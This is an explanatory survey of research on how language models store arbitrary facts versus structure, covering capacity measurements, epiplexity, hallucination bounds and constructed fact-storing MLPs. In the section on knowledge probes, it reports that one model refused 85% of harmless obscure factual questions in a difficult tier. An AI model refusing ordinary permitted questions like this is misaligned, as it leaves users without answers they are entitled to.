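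Gregory Chaitin extended the argument from computation to proof. The complexity of a set of axioms is the length of the shortest program that lists everything provable from them. Chaitin proved that no proof from a sound set of axioms can show that a particular string's complexity exceeds a limit roughly equal to the complexity of the axioms, even though all but finitely many strings exceed it. Otherwise a short program could search the proofs for such a string and print it, contradicting the proof that the string is complex. In Bédard's illustration, the standard axioms of mathematics have a complexity of 5,000 bits. Most 6,000-bit strings are then more complex than the axioms, but nobody could prove this from the axioms for any particular string.

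For typical programming languages, the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), while frontier models store terabytes. Nobody can therefore prove that a large network's weights are "unexplainable in principle", if that means that no program of, say, a million bits could generate them. Finzi and colleagues note that nobody can prove that a particular string has a large structured part either, since such a string must itself be complex.

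This limit applies to proofs about particular strings, not to claims about how someone produced the data, and there can still be good evidence about a particular string. If a researcher rolls a die to pick a sport for each of 1,500 invented athletes, the chance that the resulting list can be shortened by more than about 20 bits is less than one in a million. No comparable calculation is possible for real athletes, because nobody knows the process that matched them to their sports. Experiments on memorization therefore often use random data. The guarantee covers only the labels, though, not how a network arranges them.

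### Structure depends on the observer's computing power

Researchers usually make random labels with a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a small secret number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. A million labels made this way have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, because the generator and the seed are enough to reproduce them. But a learner that sees only the labels can't feasibly work out the seed, so for that learner the labels are effectively random.

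Finzi and colleagues define two quantities that match this intuition. Let X be data drawn from some source, and let T be a limit on computing time. They consider every program P that can, within the limit, both generate samples and calculate the probability P(x) of any string x. The best program P* is the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to state the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, written S_T(X). The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to that observer. For coin flips, the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is about one bit per flip. Both are tiny for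 a string that just repeats 01.

Finzi and colleagues consider a pseudorandom generator that expands k random bits into n. They prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the output has a time-bounded entropy of more than n − 2 − nε and an epiplexity of at most c + nε. Here c is a constant, and ε is the negligible amount by which the output falls short of looking perfectly random to such an observer. The output is therefore almost pure noise to this observer, although it contains only k bits of true randomness. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which modern cryptography relies on but nobody has proved.

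Experiments with cellular automata show that whether data looks structured or random can depend on the observer's computing power. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits identify any one of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to look at a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly on rule 54 as they learned more of its structure. An observer with unlimited computing power would find all three rules equally simple.

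In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly seemed to learn increasingly elaborate shortcuts as their computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, models that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped. These models had probably learned to apply the rule step by step, so whether something counts as structure or residue can depend on the observer.

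This matters for interpretability because the network and the researcher are different observers. Someone who took apart one of the shortcut models might find a large collection of patterns with no simple principle behind them. Knowing rule 54 would give them a short explanation of the data, but not of how that model makes its predictions. Conversely, a network can use a rule that the researcher mistakes for a lookup table.

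More computing power helps little with arbitrary facts, such as those about balloons in Lillicrap and Kording's example. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a much simpler program simulating basic physics might generate natural data, but they say no physically possible observer is likely to have the computing power to run it.

### Measurements on text, chess and images

Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The simpler method needs only the record of a training run. It takes the loss on each batch before the network trains on it, subtracts the final network's loss, and adds up the differences, which gives the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

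This method gives only a rough estimate because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference isn't guaranteed to be a bound on anything. A more rigorous method trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify which samples the student trains on. The rigorous method is typically two to ten times slower. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

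With the rigorous method and models of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. In each case, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. For the images, more than 99% of the information was random, mostly exact pixel values. Estimates for much larger datasets, based on published scaling laws, also ranked language highest and images lowest.

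The order of the data also matters. Chess games were harder to predict when the final board came before the moves, but models trained on that order learned more structure. They were later about as good at chess puzzles as models trained with the moves first, and better at judging who was winning.

These measurements don't show how much of a network's knowledge follows rules. Suppose a corpus mentions each of the 1,500 athletes' sports a hundred times. The best program would store the list once, in up to 2,377 bits, rather than encode each athlete's sport again at every mention. Those bits would count as epiplexity, although they are a lookup table. High epiplexity means there is a lot to learn from the data, and some of it may be learnable only as a list. The random share is mostly detail that a model never stores, such as a writer's choice between two equally good words.

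### Theories that separate structure from random facts

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction between structure and facts into a theory of language models. The theory starts from the structure function: as the size limit on a model rises, the best model should first capture grammar, which helps with every sentence, then common facts, then rarer ones, and finally noise such as the exact wording of a sentence.

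To prove results about this order, Pan and colleagues assume that text comes from a source with two parts. The syntax part has a fixed number of parameters. The knowledge part keeps growing, because each new sentence expresses either an existing item of knowledge or a new one. If the first n − 1 sentences have covered J items, and item k has come up N_k times, the next sentence expresses

- item k with probability (N_k − α) / (n − 1 + β)
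- a new item with probability (β + αJ) / (n − 1 + β)

The constants α (between 0 and 1) and β control how quickly new items appear. Items that are already common tend to become more common, which produces a few very frequent facts and a long tail of rare ones.

Their theorem on training data bounds the avoidable loss per sentence after N sentences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the syntax part of the bound shrinks as 1/N and the knowledge part as 1/N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much text cuts the syntax part a hundredfold but the knowledge part only tenfold. The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian learner and independent sentences from this source. It also assumes that the parameters are bounded and that small changes to them have only small effects on the text.

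A second theorem covers models with limited memory. It leaves out syntax and supposes that the model's designer knows the true source and can store at most C bits about it. It also assumes that the frequency of items falls as a power of their rank, that the error on each item shrinks exponentially with the bits spent on it, and that the items are independent once the model is known. Under these assumptions, the avoidable loss falls as C^(1−1/α), and the model learns almost nothing about items ranked far beyond C. In experiments with facts about invented people, small models failed on people below a certain frequency, even after sufficient training. Whether a network learns a fact may therefore depend on how common the fact is. But the theory assumes the split between syntax and knowledge, so it can't show that trained networks keep the two apart.

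Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study facts that have no structure. A model is given a list of true statements, drawn at random from a much larger collection of plausible ones, and must then give any statement in the collection a confidence score between 0 and 1. Guo and Li prove a lower bound on the memory needed per fact. The bound is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores for facts and the scores for non-facts that keeps errors within the permitted limits. This divergence measures, in bits, how different the two sets of scores are. The theorem applies when the number of facts is large but their share of the collection approaches zero, everything off the list counts as false, and the way errors are measured meets mild conditions. The bound is attainable in the limit.

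With the usual logarithmic loss, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact the same high confidence, give a fraction q of false statements that same confidence, and give the rest zero. This holds as long as some error is allowed on both facts and false statements and the task isn't trivial. Storing facts this way takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. At 10 bits per fact, one in 1,024 false statements gets the same confidence as a fact, or nearly a million in a billion. No confidence threshold can remove them without also removing the facts.

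Guo and Li tested this with small transformers trained on 15,145 random strings of letters. In the case they report, the difference between the scores for facts and non-facts was about 12% larger than the theoretical minimum for the model's error rates. When they fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on random ID numbers or real book numbers, the excess was 14–22%, with no visible difference between the two kinds. This suggests that some confident errors have no explanation beyond a lack of space. Guo and Li also describe a data structure that approaches the limit using hash functions, which assign random-looking codes to statements. It accepts a false statement when the statement's code happens to match a stored one, regardless of the statement's content. The theorem doesn't show that networks make their errors this way.

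Real facts often come in groups, however. Someone who knows a person's year of birth can work out how old they turned in any other year. Wang and colleagues calculate how much this saves. In their basic theorem there are N questions with r possible answers each, and the true answers are random. A learner sees M of the answers and keeps B bits. Its error rate on a random question is at least

(M/N)·δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)·(1 − 1/r)

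where δ(b) is the lowest error rate possible with b bits per fact, which follows from the formula used for the athletes. The left-hand term comes from facts that the learner saw but stored imperfectly, and the right-hand term from guesses about facts it never saw. The theorem doesn't charge the learner for remembering which questions it has seen.

If each base fact determines the answers to c questions through known one-to-one transformations, M/N becomes cM/N, while the memory per base fact stays at B/M. With ten possible answers, storing 2,500 independent facts perfectly takes about 8,300 bits. If 250 base facts determine the same 2,500 answers, only those 250 still have to be stored individually, which takes about 830 bits. With only 160 bits of memory, the theoretical error rate is 79% for 2,000 independent facts, but 53% for 250 base facts that answer 2,500 questions.

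The network must encode the transformations and use them to derive answers, because storing every derived answer separately would save no memory. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on invented facts, training only a small set of added weights. The models handled more questions before making errors when the questions shared base facts, so they must have used at least part of the shared structure.

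## Experiments that count how much a network has memorized

An experimenter who draws the training data at random knows how many bits they contain, and can use a trained network's predictions to measure how many of those bits it has stored. This avoids the need for the Kolmogorov complexity of what the network has learned, which cannot be computed. If the network assigns probability p to the right answer, stating that answer using its predictions takes log₂(1/p) bits. For example, if three sports are equally likely, stating an athlete's sport takes 1.585 bits without the network. A network that assigns 90% probability to the right sport reduces this to 0.152 bits, so it has stored 1.433 bits about that athlete. Adding up these savings over the dataset and dividing by the number of weights gives a rate in bits per parameter.

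### Facts in synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this rate with biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. These details have about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so specifying one person's takes 47.6 bits. The city where the person works adds no bits, because it follows from the employer. The network also has to learn which names occur. For a million people drawn from 160 million possible names, that adds about 7.3 bits per person.

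Allen-Zhu and Li turned the details into English sentences, choosing from 50 templates for each attribute and shuffling the order. They trained models with between 1 million and 0.5 billion parameters, then counted the loss only on the names and details, because predicting template words such as "was born on" requires no knowledge of the person. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After only 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter.

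Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each had almost no effect on what the models remembered, so the facts took up about a quarter of the space in the rounded weights. Rounding to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models without any MLP layers also stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, although past work had linked factual recall mainly to those layers. After only 100 exposures, they stored less than models with MLP layers, by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can therefore store facts, at least when the network has no MLP layers.

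### Random strings

A network trained on the biographies has to learn some English along with the facts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings, which left nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits and N strings take 704N. The amount memorized is 704N minus the number of bits needed to encode the strings with the trained model's help.

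Models that were large enough memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorized bits levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest value as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

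### Why the rates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, so any weights that handle sentence structure lower their rate, while Morris and colleagues count every token. Morris and colleagues also repeated their training data many more times. They trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so a model with a dataset of 35,700 strings was trained on each one about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that more than 1,000 exposures would help much. No experiment has shown how much each difference contributes to the gap between the two results.

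Measured rates vary across set-ups. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to give random answers to four-token questions and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the random-string method to adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. On a model with random weights, an adapter stored 0.71 bits per trainable parameter. Adding a single trainable number to rescale the model's output raised this to 3.23. A rate of 2 or 3.6 bits therefore depends on the architecture, task and training procedure, and is a lower bound on what better training could achieve.

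Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, challenge the idea that capacity grows in proportion to size, and attribute earlier results supporting it to limited training and tuning. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with up to 40,000 exposures and an extensive search for good training settings. For between 45 and 49,920 facts, the smallest width that allowed perfect recall grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

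This looks like a far better rate, but it leaves out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and relation. In these experiments the vocabulary grew with the number of facts. N random facts about a vocabulary of that size contain on the order of N log N bits, and the table's parameters also grow roughly as N log N. The remaining weights grow only as (log N)² and can't hold that much information at any fixed precision, so most of it must be in the table. The result is therefore compatible with a constant rate across all parameters, though it shows that the apparent law can depend on which weights are counted. Basareh and colleagues also found that networks could store more facts when some followed from others, for example because a relation was symmetric.

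### When the data exceed the capacity

Once a dataset of random strings exceeds a model's capacity, the total amount the model memorizes stays about the same, so it memorizes less of each string as the dataset grows. With real text, a model can also save space by learning patterns. To separate memorization from pattern learning, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. They counted a passage as memorized to the extent that the model being tested needed fewer bits to encode it than the reference model did.

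As Morris and colleagues added more web text, this "unintended memorization" rose until the model was roughly full, then fell. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved once the dataset exceeded that capacity, a pattern known as double descent. They suggest that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalize. Even then, some passages stayed memorized, mostly those with rare words. Of the twenty passages most memorized by one model trained on mostly English text, seventeen contained text in other languages, such as Japanese.

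The fall doesn't show that the models stored fewer isolated facts, because unintended memorization is different from pure memorization. It measures what a model has kept from its particular training sample. If the reference model's training data repeats many times that LeBron James plays for the Lakers, the reference model predicts "Lakers" as well as the smaller model does. The fact then counts as general knowledge, although no rule implies it.

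A network also doesn't have to run out of space to generalize. Song and Ye trained transformers on half of all division problems modulo a prime number, which follow a rule the model can learn. With the prime 113, there are 6,328 training problems, and storing random answers to them would take about 43,000 bits. At the measured rate, a model with about 55,000 parameters could memorize that many bits. Yet models with estimated capacities well above that learned to solve new problems as soon as they learned the training problems. Only even larger models memorized first and generalized later, which researchers call grokking.

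Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data a model needed to memorize random answers and how many it needed to learn division. Increasing the model's size sped up memorizing more than it sped up learning the rule. Consistent grokking began near the size where memorizing became faster, although the two sizes differed by a systematic offset. A network with ample capacity to memorize the answers may therefore learn the rule first because training finds it sooner.

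### From rules to particular strings

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) follows this competition during training, using an invented language with a known grammar. The language has 60 tokens, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). Each string has one token from each of A to E, in that order, with a U token either before or after them. The training set contains 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE sequences, each with all 20 combinations of U token and position, for a million strings.

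Two baselines separate the grammar from knowledge of particular strings:

- A network that has learned nothing gives all 60 tokens equal probability at each of six positions, so a string takes 6 × log₂(60) = 35.44 bits.
- A network that knows only the grammar needs one bit for the position of U and log₂(10) bits for each token, or 1 + 6 × log₂(10) = 20.93 bits.

Learning the grammar can therefore save at most 14.51 bits per string. If a network saves more than this on the strings it has seen, it must have stored information about which strings were in the training set. Even perfect knowledge of the million training strings would leave log₂(1,000,000) = 19.93 bits per string, only one bit less than the grammar alone.

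Recording which 50,000 of the 100,000 cores appeared takes about 100,000 bits, because the cores were chosen at random and the record can't be compressed. Sorting 60 tokens into the six categories takes only about 141 bits.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained three transformers of different sizes and tested them on familiar strings and on strings with new cores. In all three, the bits needed for both kinds of string first fell together towards the grammar baseline. In the smallest network, they stayed near it. In the middle one, the bits for familiar strings later fell below the baseline and those for new strings rose above it. This gap grew much wider in the largest network, which by the end gave nearly every familiar test string a higher probability than nearly every new one. The pattern held in three repetitions with different random choices.

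Storage capacity may explain why the size of the network mattered. The dimensions of the three networks imply very roughly 2,000, 28,000 and 200,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could store about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits. The list of cores would be far too big for the smallest network, would only just fit in the middle one, and would fit easily in the largest. The 3.6-bit rate comes from a different task, so only the orders of magnitude are informative.

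In a related experiment with two-token dependencies, the largest network first organized its token vectors so that even artificial vectors near the middle of a category produced the right predictions. After long training, these artificial vectors no longer produced the right predictions, although real tokens from the category mostly still did. A researcher who examined only the final network could miss a rule that the network had represented more clearly earlier in training.

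Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott present their results as evidence against the view that models memorize until they are full and only then generalize. But Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while the artificial-language study followed each network through training on one dataset. A network can learn a rule early in training and still end up memorizing the examples if the dataset is small enough.

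### Obscure facts in deployed models

Outsiders usually don't know a commercial model's training data or number of parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026), the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tries to estimate the size of such models by asking them obscure questions. Li calls a fact incompressible if nobody can work it out from other known facts or from regularities in language. For example, a university founded between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible founding years, so specifying the year takes about 9 bits, or somewhat less because some periods saw more foundings than others.

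The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many are about when an institution was founded or what a computer scientist works on. Li ran it on 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to the scores against the logarithm of size. In the current version, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

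The score is not a direct count of stored bits. At 9 bits each, the answers to all 1,400 questions would take about 12,600 bits, which a network with a few thousand parameters could hold if trained on them. The line works only if the questions fairly sample what models learn from ordinary training, and if different developers train their models in similar enough ways.

The April 2026 version drew attention for estimating that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models, which guess wrongly more often, so scores appeared to rise more slowly with size and a high score implied an enormous model. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions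 as ambiguous or wrong, including some about researchers who share a name. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, though they warned against trusting the new estimate too.

Li replied that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and reports ranges, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Refusals are also a problem because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the questions in one difficult tier, while the older model refused 15%.

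The finding that models of a fixed size aren't improving at recalling obscure facts has held up better. Developers have made small models much better at reasoning, and under one proposed law, capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. If this applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturgeon and Chan had tested the same claim on the first version with several controls, and it held under all of them. We would expect this if reasoning can be compressed and isolated facts can't. But it doesn't show that the models have reached their storage capacity, since they might also have failed to improve because their training data rarely mention such facts.

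### A bit budget for a model with 7 billion parameters

The measured rates put a rough ceiling on how long a list a model could hold. For 7 billion parameters, the budget is:

| Bits per parameter | Total bits | Founding years at 9 bits | Biographies at 47.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 exposures) | 7 billion | 0.8 billion | 147 million |
| 2 (1,000 exposures) | 14 billion | 1.6 billion | 294 million |
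| 3.6 (random strings) | 25 billion | 2.8 billion | 529 million |

Each column assumes that the model stores nothing else and that the question supplies the name. The ceiling is empirical, since better training might raise the rates. The absolute limit is 56 billion bits, the size of the weights at 8 bits each.

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. They estimate that these contain at most 20.5 billion words, so their claim amounts to less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. They didn't measure this figure, and it depends on what counts as knowledge. Real models may also store much less than the maximum. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

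More importantly, we can't tell from a model's capacity what that capacity is used for. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model stores 100 million isolated facts at 10 bits each. They take up 1 billion bits, or 7% of its capacity at 2 bits per parameter. A billion such facts would take up 71%. In either case, the remaining bits could hold grammar, arithmetic and common phrases, or nothing useful. Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language, but doesn't measure any of the three.

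In the capacity experiments, the network had little to learn except a list, so the list made up nearly all the information it stored. Ordinary text also has rules to learn, as did the artificial language. Early in training on that language, the largest network knew the grammar, which takes about 141 bits to state, but almost nothing about particular strings. By the end, with the same number of parameters, it had also learned a great deal about a list that takes about 100,000 bits to state.

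## Experiments on how memorized facts are arranged inside a network

The number of stored bits measures how much a network has memorized, but doesn't explain how it retrieves a particular fact. As with a telephone directory, the lookup might have a short explanation even if the entries have none. Researchers can find out what such an explanation could look like by building the lookup by hand, because if they choose every weight themselves, they know exactly how retrieval works.

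### Building an MLP that stores chosen facts

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, treat a fact as a link from a key to a value, such as France to Paris. Each key and value has its own vector. The MLP takes a key's vector and outputs another. The model then scores each value by the dot product of its vector with this output (the sum of the products of matching entries) and answers with the value that scores highest. The MLP counts as storing a set of facts if the correct value scores highest for every key. Language models score possible next tokens in the same way.

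The design has to work for any assignment of values to keys, including one that links France to Washington, so it can't rely on any regularity in the facts. Specifying one of V values for each of K keys takes K × log₂(V) bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights has to grow at least as fast as K × log(V).

The first part of the construction, the encoder, turns each key into a chosen number. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, explain it with artificial keys that have a 1 in one position, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. Suppose there are three positions, and the encoder should output 7 for the key (1, −1, 0). It processes the key in two branches:

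- One branch applies a ReLU, which turns the key into (1, 0, 0).
- The other multiplies the key by a matrix A that has zeros on its diagonal and −7 in row 1, column 2. The first entry of the result is (−7) × (−1) = 7.

Multiplying the two branches entry by entry leaves only the 7. Each of the other five possible keys selects a different entry of A, so the matrix is a table with one cell per key.

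Realistic keys don't correspond so neatly to the cells of a matrix. For these keys, Dugan and colleagues put random numbers in the first branch and replace the ReLU with a smooth function. The output then depends linearly on the entries of A, so solving one system of linear equations gives the right A for almost any set of keys. Each fact now affects many weights, but the procedure is still fully explicit.

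An output vector with d entries would need d such encoders, or about d × K weights, which is far above the bound if d is in the thousands. The second part of the construction, the decoder, avoids this. The output only has to score the right value above the others, not match its vector exactly. The encoder can therefore produce a short code, which a random matrix expands to full length. Random matrices roughly preserve dot products, so the code's length only has to grow as log(V)/ρ². The "decodability" ρ measures how clearly the best possible outputs can separate each value from its closest competitor.

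The whole MLP needs a number of weights proportional to K × log(V)/ρ². If the values are well spread out, that number grows at the same rate as the bound. An earlier construction by Nichani, Lee and Bietti had a proven weight count of K × log¹²(V). The new construction matches the bound in weights but not in bits, because for evenly spread vectors it also needs more bits per weight as the number of keys grows.

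On evenly spread vectors, MLPs trained by gradient descent stored the same facts with about a twentieth of the weights that the constructed MLPs needed. When Dugan and colleagues kept the encoder–decoder design but trained both parts, the gap shrank to a factor of about four. Decodability predicted how large both the trained and the constructed MLPs had to be, with an R² above 0.97. This suggests that the arrangement of the answers limits both kinds of MLP, but they could share that limit and still store facts by different mechanisms.

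### A simpler recipe: Hebbian memory

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a construction that doesn't require solving any equations. It uses a Hebbian memory, an old model of association that responds to a query with a weighted sum of every stored value. The weight on each value depends on how similar its key is to the query. For keys kᵢ with values vᵢ, the construction is

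φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

B = the sum of vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ over all facts

MLP(x) = Bφ(x) = the sum of vᵢ × (φ(kᵢ) · φ(x)) over all facts

A and G are random matrices, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With suitable scaling, φ(k) · φ(x) is approximately the square of the dot product k · x. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues) describes this as a soft lookup, because the matching key gets a large weight and the others get small ones.

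Three facts are enough to see it work. Let France be (1, 0), Japan (0, 1) and Peru (0.6, 0.8), and give Paris, Tokyo and Lima perpendicular vectors of length 1. With keys this short, three hand-picked neurons can replace the random ones and compute the squared dot product exactly: φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). The scores are:

| Query | Paris | Tokyo | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
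| Japan | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Peru | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

The right capital scores highest every time, although Peru also partly activates the other two. Squaring helps because without it, Tokyo would score 0.8 on the Peru query, closer to Lima's score.

Suppose someone scrambles the capitals, so that France goes with Lima, Japan with Paris and Peru with Tokyo. The column headings in the table change, but the numbers don't. The explanation of how the network retrieves an answer also stays the same, although the list of answers is different.

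Garcia and colleagues use the gap between the right value's score and a wrong one's to work out how many facts fit. The matching key contributes a signal to this gap, and all the other keys contribute interference. For F facts, m neurons and evenly spread vectors of length d, they prove that the smallest gap is, with high probability, at least

1 − C × √(F × log(F) / (m × d))

where C is a constant. The gap is sure to be positive once m × d exceeds C² × F × log(F). Since m × d is proportional to the number of weights, this again matches the growth of the bound. It also means that an MLP can hold many more facts than it has neurons. Garcia and colleagues point out that earlier models, which assigned facts to individual neurons, can't store facts this efficiently.

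A transformer needs more than a barely positive gap, because attention passes the MLP only an approximate version of the key. If the query for Japan arrives as (0.4, 0.9), Tokyo scores 0.81 but Lima scores 0.92, and the network gives the wrong capital. Garcia and colleagues tested this by hiding a key among irrelevant tokens, and found that transformers started to answer reliably only when the gap was well above zero.

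Gradient descent also produced smaller MLPs in this comparison. The best version of the Hebbian construction, which fits its matrices to the data by least squares instead of drawing them at random, needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained MLPs, but at most three times as many inside a one-layer transformer.

### Explaining retrieval without explaining content

The Hebbian recipe is three lines long, but one of them is a sum over every fact. Rebuilding the network requires the recipe, the vectors, the random numbers and the full list of which value goes with which key. If the facts are arbitrary, nothing can shorten that list. The construction therefore fully explains how the network retrieves facts but doesn't explain the facts themselves.

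It also shows that retrieval can be explained without meaningful intermediate values. With random matrices, each neuron holds the product of two arbitrary mixtures of the key's entries, a value unrelated to countries or capitals. This agrees with the Google DeepMind team's argument that pure memorization leaves nothing meaningful to find between the question and the answer. But someone who knows the recipe can still predict what happens if a key becomes noisy or two keys move closer together.

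Separating retrieval from content can help with editing facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to say who wrote particular books, using a fixed MLP that stored the facts. They then replaced that MLP with one in which 10% of the facts were changed, without training the transformer any further. The edited model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines getting the new facts right, keeping the old ones and handling paraphrases, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2% on the rest of the text. The MLPs in this test were trained by gradient descent, but a constructed version also scored above 0.98 in a similar test.

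However, these transformers were set up to rely on the MLP. In the earlier experiments, Dugan and colleagues removed the connections that let information bypass the MLP and fixed parts of the attention layer so that it couldn't store the facts. An ordinary language model doesn't have these restrictions, and its facts may be spread over many layers.

Garcia and colleagues prove that every MLP of this kind, trained or constructed, is exactly a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs after a correction for correlations between its neurons. This doesn't settle how trained models store facts, because the theorem applies equally to an MLP that follows a rule. Any sufficiently varied set of inputs can serve as the stored keys. Like the observation that every neuron is a lookup table, the theorem is true of all networks, so we can't use it to determine what a particular one has learned. The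 size gap also suggests that training finds something more efficient than the recipe. Garcia and colleagues leave the MLPs of pretrained language models to future work.

### When memorized facts form a map

Both constructions take the keys' vectors as given, but a network trained from scratch can also change those vectors. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that networks often arrange them into something like a map. This is the strongest evidence against picturing memorized facts as a plain lookup table.

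They compare two ways in which a network could score whether entity v goes with entity u, where Φ(u) is the vector for u:

- In associative memory, the score is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). The vectors are arbitrary, and the matrix W holds the list of pairs.
- In geometric memory, the score is Φ(u) · Φ(v). The vectors themselves hold the pairs, and they can also show how closely two entities are related when the pair never appeared in training.

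To tell the two apart, they used a graph with a central node and many separate arms of equal length. The training data included every edge in both directions, as pairs of neighbouring nodes. For 75% of the arms, they also trained the model to take the node at the tip and name the first node after the centre on the path to it. They then tested the model on the remaining arms. On a graph with 10,000 arms, a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, transformers and Mamba models, which have a different architecture, answered up to 100% of these questions correctly, although some graphs were harder.

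With a lookup table, the model would have to work inwards from the tip one node at a time. Training doesn't reward the intermediate steps, and both theory and experiments suggest that such chains are very hard to learn. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors at random values, a transformer still failed after 50,000 passes through the data. When training could change the vectors, those for the tip and the first node of the same arm ended up close together. The model could then find the answer by comparing the tip's vector with those of the central node's neighbours, without following the arm node by node.

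This arrangement also appeared in models trained only on edges, so the questions about paths didn't cause it. On a ring of 15 nodes, for example, the similarity between two nodes' vectors fell gradually with their distance around the ring, though the training data contained only pairs of neighbours. "Lies on arm 412" is a property that several nodes share, so a network can develop readable macrofeatures even when its task is to memorize individual links.

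Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested three other explanations for the map and rejected all of them:

- **Lack of room.** The same small networks could memorize the edges with their vectors frozen, so nothing forced them to build a map.
- **Ease of learning.** In wide networks, gradient descent found a lookup table within two steps, while the map took a hundred or more.
- **Brevity.** For a ring of n nodes, listing each node's neighbour takes n × log₂(n) bits. Giving each node two coordinates takes about 2n × log₂(n/2). With 15 nodes, that is 59 bits for the list and 87 for the map.

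The bit counts show that facts can become easier to read without becoming shorter to state. One sentence can describe the overall shape of the largest graph. But if someone numbers its 50,000 nodes at random, recording each node's position takes about 590,000 bits, and no map can appreciably reduce that.

### Where the map comes from

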